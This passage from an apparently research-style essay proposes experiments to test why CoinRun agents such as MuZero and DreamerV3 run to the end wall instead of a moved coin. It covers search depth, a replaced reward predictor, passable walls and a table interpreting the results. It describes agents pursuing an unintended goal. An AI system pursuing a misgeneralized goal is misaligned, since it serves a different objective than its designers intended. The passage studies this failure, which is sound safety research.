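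Changing the scene is more reliable than mapping which pixels influence the network. For Langosco and colleagues' agent, such maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, but often didn't make clear whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Blüml and colleagues warn that in Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles even though the agent relies on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

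To test the effect of search, experimenters could have MuZero play the same levels without search and then with, for example, 10, 50 and 250 simulations per move. Longer searches can also worsen its play because errors in the model compound, so the experimenters should repeat the comparison on ordinary levels, and with the real game in place of the learned dynamics.

**A correct reward predictor.** Finally, the experimenters would replace the reward predictor with one trained on levels where the coin and the wall are apart. The new predictor would read the agent's existing hidden states, and the rest of the agent would stay the same. If the new predictor couldn't learn to recognize the coin from those states, the model probably didn't encode the coin.

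In MuZero, the replacement would affect the search immediately. The Q-learning control also adds a predicted reward to its estimate for each action, so it might take a coin that is one step away. In DreamerV3, the replacement would change nothing until the actor trained again. The experimenters could instead let DreamerV3's model choose actions by searching, as PlaNet does, to see whether the model contains the information the actor ignores. They could also test *MuDreamer* (2024), a version of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstructing the screen, to see whether reconstruction makes an agent more likely to pursue the coin.

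### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent often dies or gets stuck before it passes the coin | Lost ability |
| The agent reaches the end but collects no more coins than when they are invisible | A wrong goal, or a model that doesn't encode the coin |
| More search helps MuZero collect nearby coins but not distant ones | A correct reward predictor with a critic that values the end |
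| More search makes MuZero reach the bare wall more reliably | A reward predictor or critic that values the wall |
| A correct reward predictor makes MuZero collect the coin | The original reward predictor was at fault |
| DreamerV3's actor ignores the coin, but a search with its model finds it | The actor was at fault |

Some results would be ambiguous without the agent's predicted rewards and value estimates. For example, if more search made MuZero better at reaching the bare wall, high predicted rewards there would suggest that the reward predictor was at fault. Correct predicted rewards with high value estimates would suggest that the critic was at fault instead.

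Another check would be to test MuZero on levels where the agent can pass through the end wall, as was done with PPO. If MuZero ran through the wall when it used only its policy network, but stopped there when it searched, the critic would probably be determining which moves the search chose. The agent would then be pursuing one wrong goal with search and a different one without it.

Comparing the agents would show whether a world model affects which goal an agent pursues. If MuZero collected the moved coin more often than the Q-learning control, but only when MuZero searched, the benefit would come from planning at decision time. If it also did so without search, training with the model would have changed what the policy learned to pursue. If all four agents ran past the coin equally often, the world model would have made no difference to the goal, and varying the coin's position in training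 would be the better remedy.

These comparisons would need several training runs per agent. Langosco and colleagues report that each PPO run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and MuZero and DreamerV3 would need far more computation. But anyone who already has a MuZero or DreamerV3 agent that plays CoinRun well could run a first version of the test without new training, by moving the coin and recording where the agent goes.
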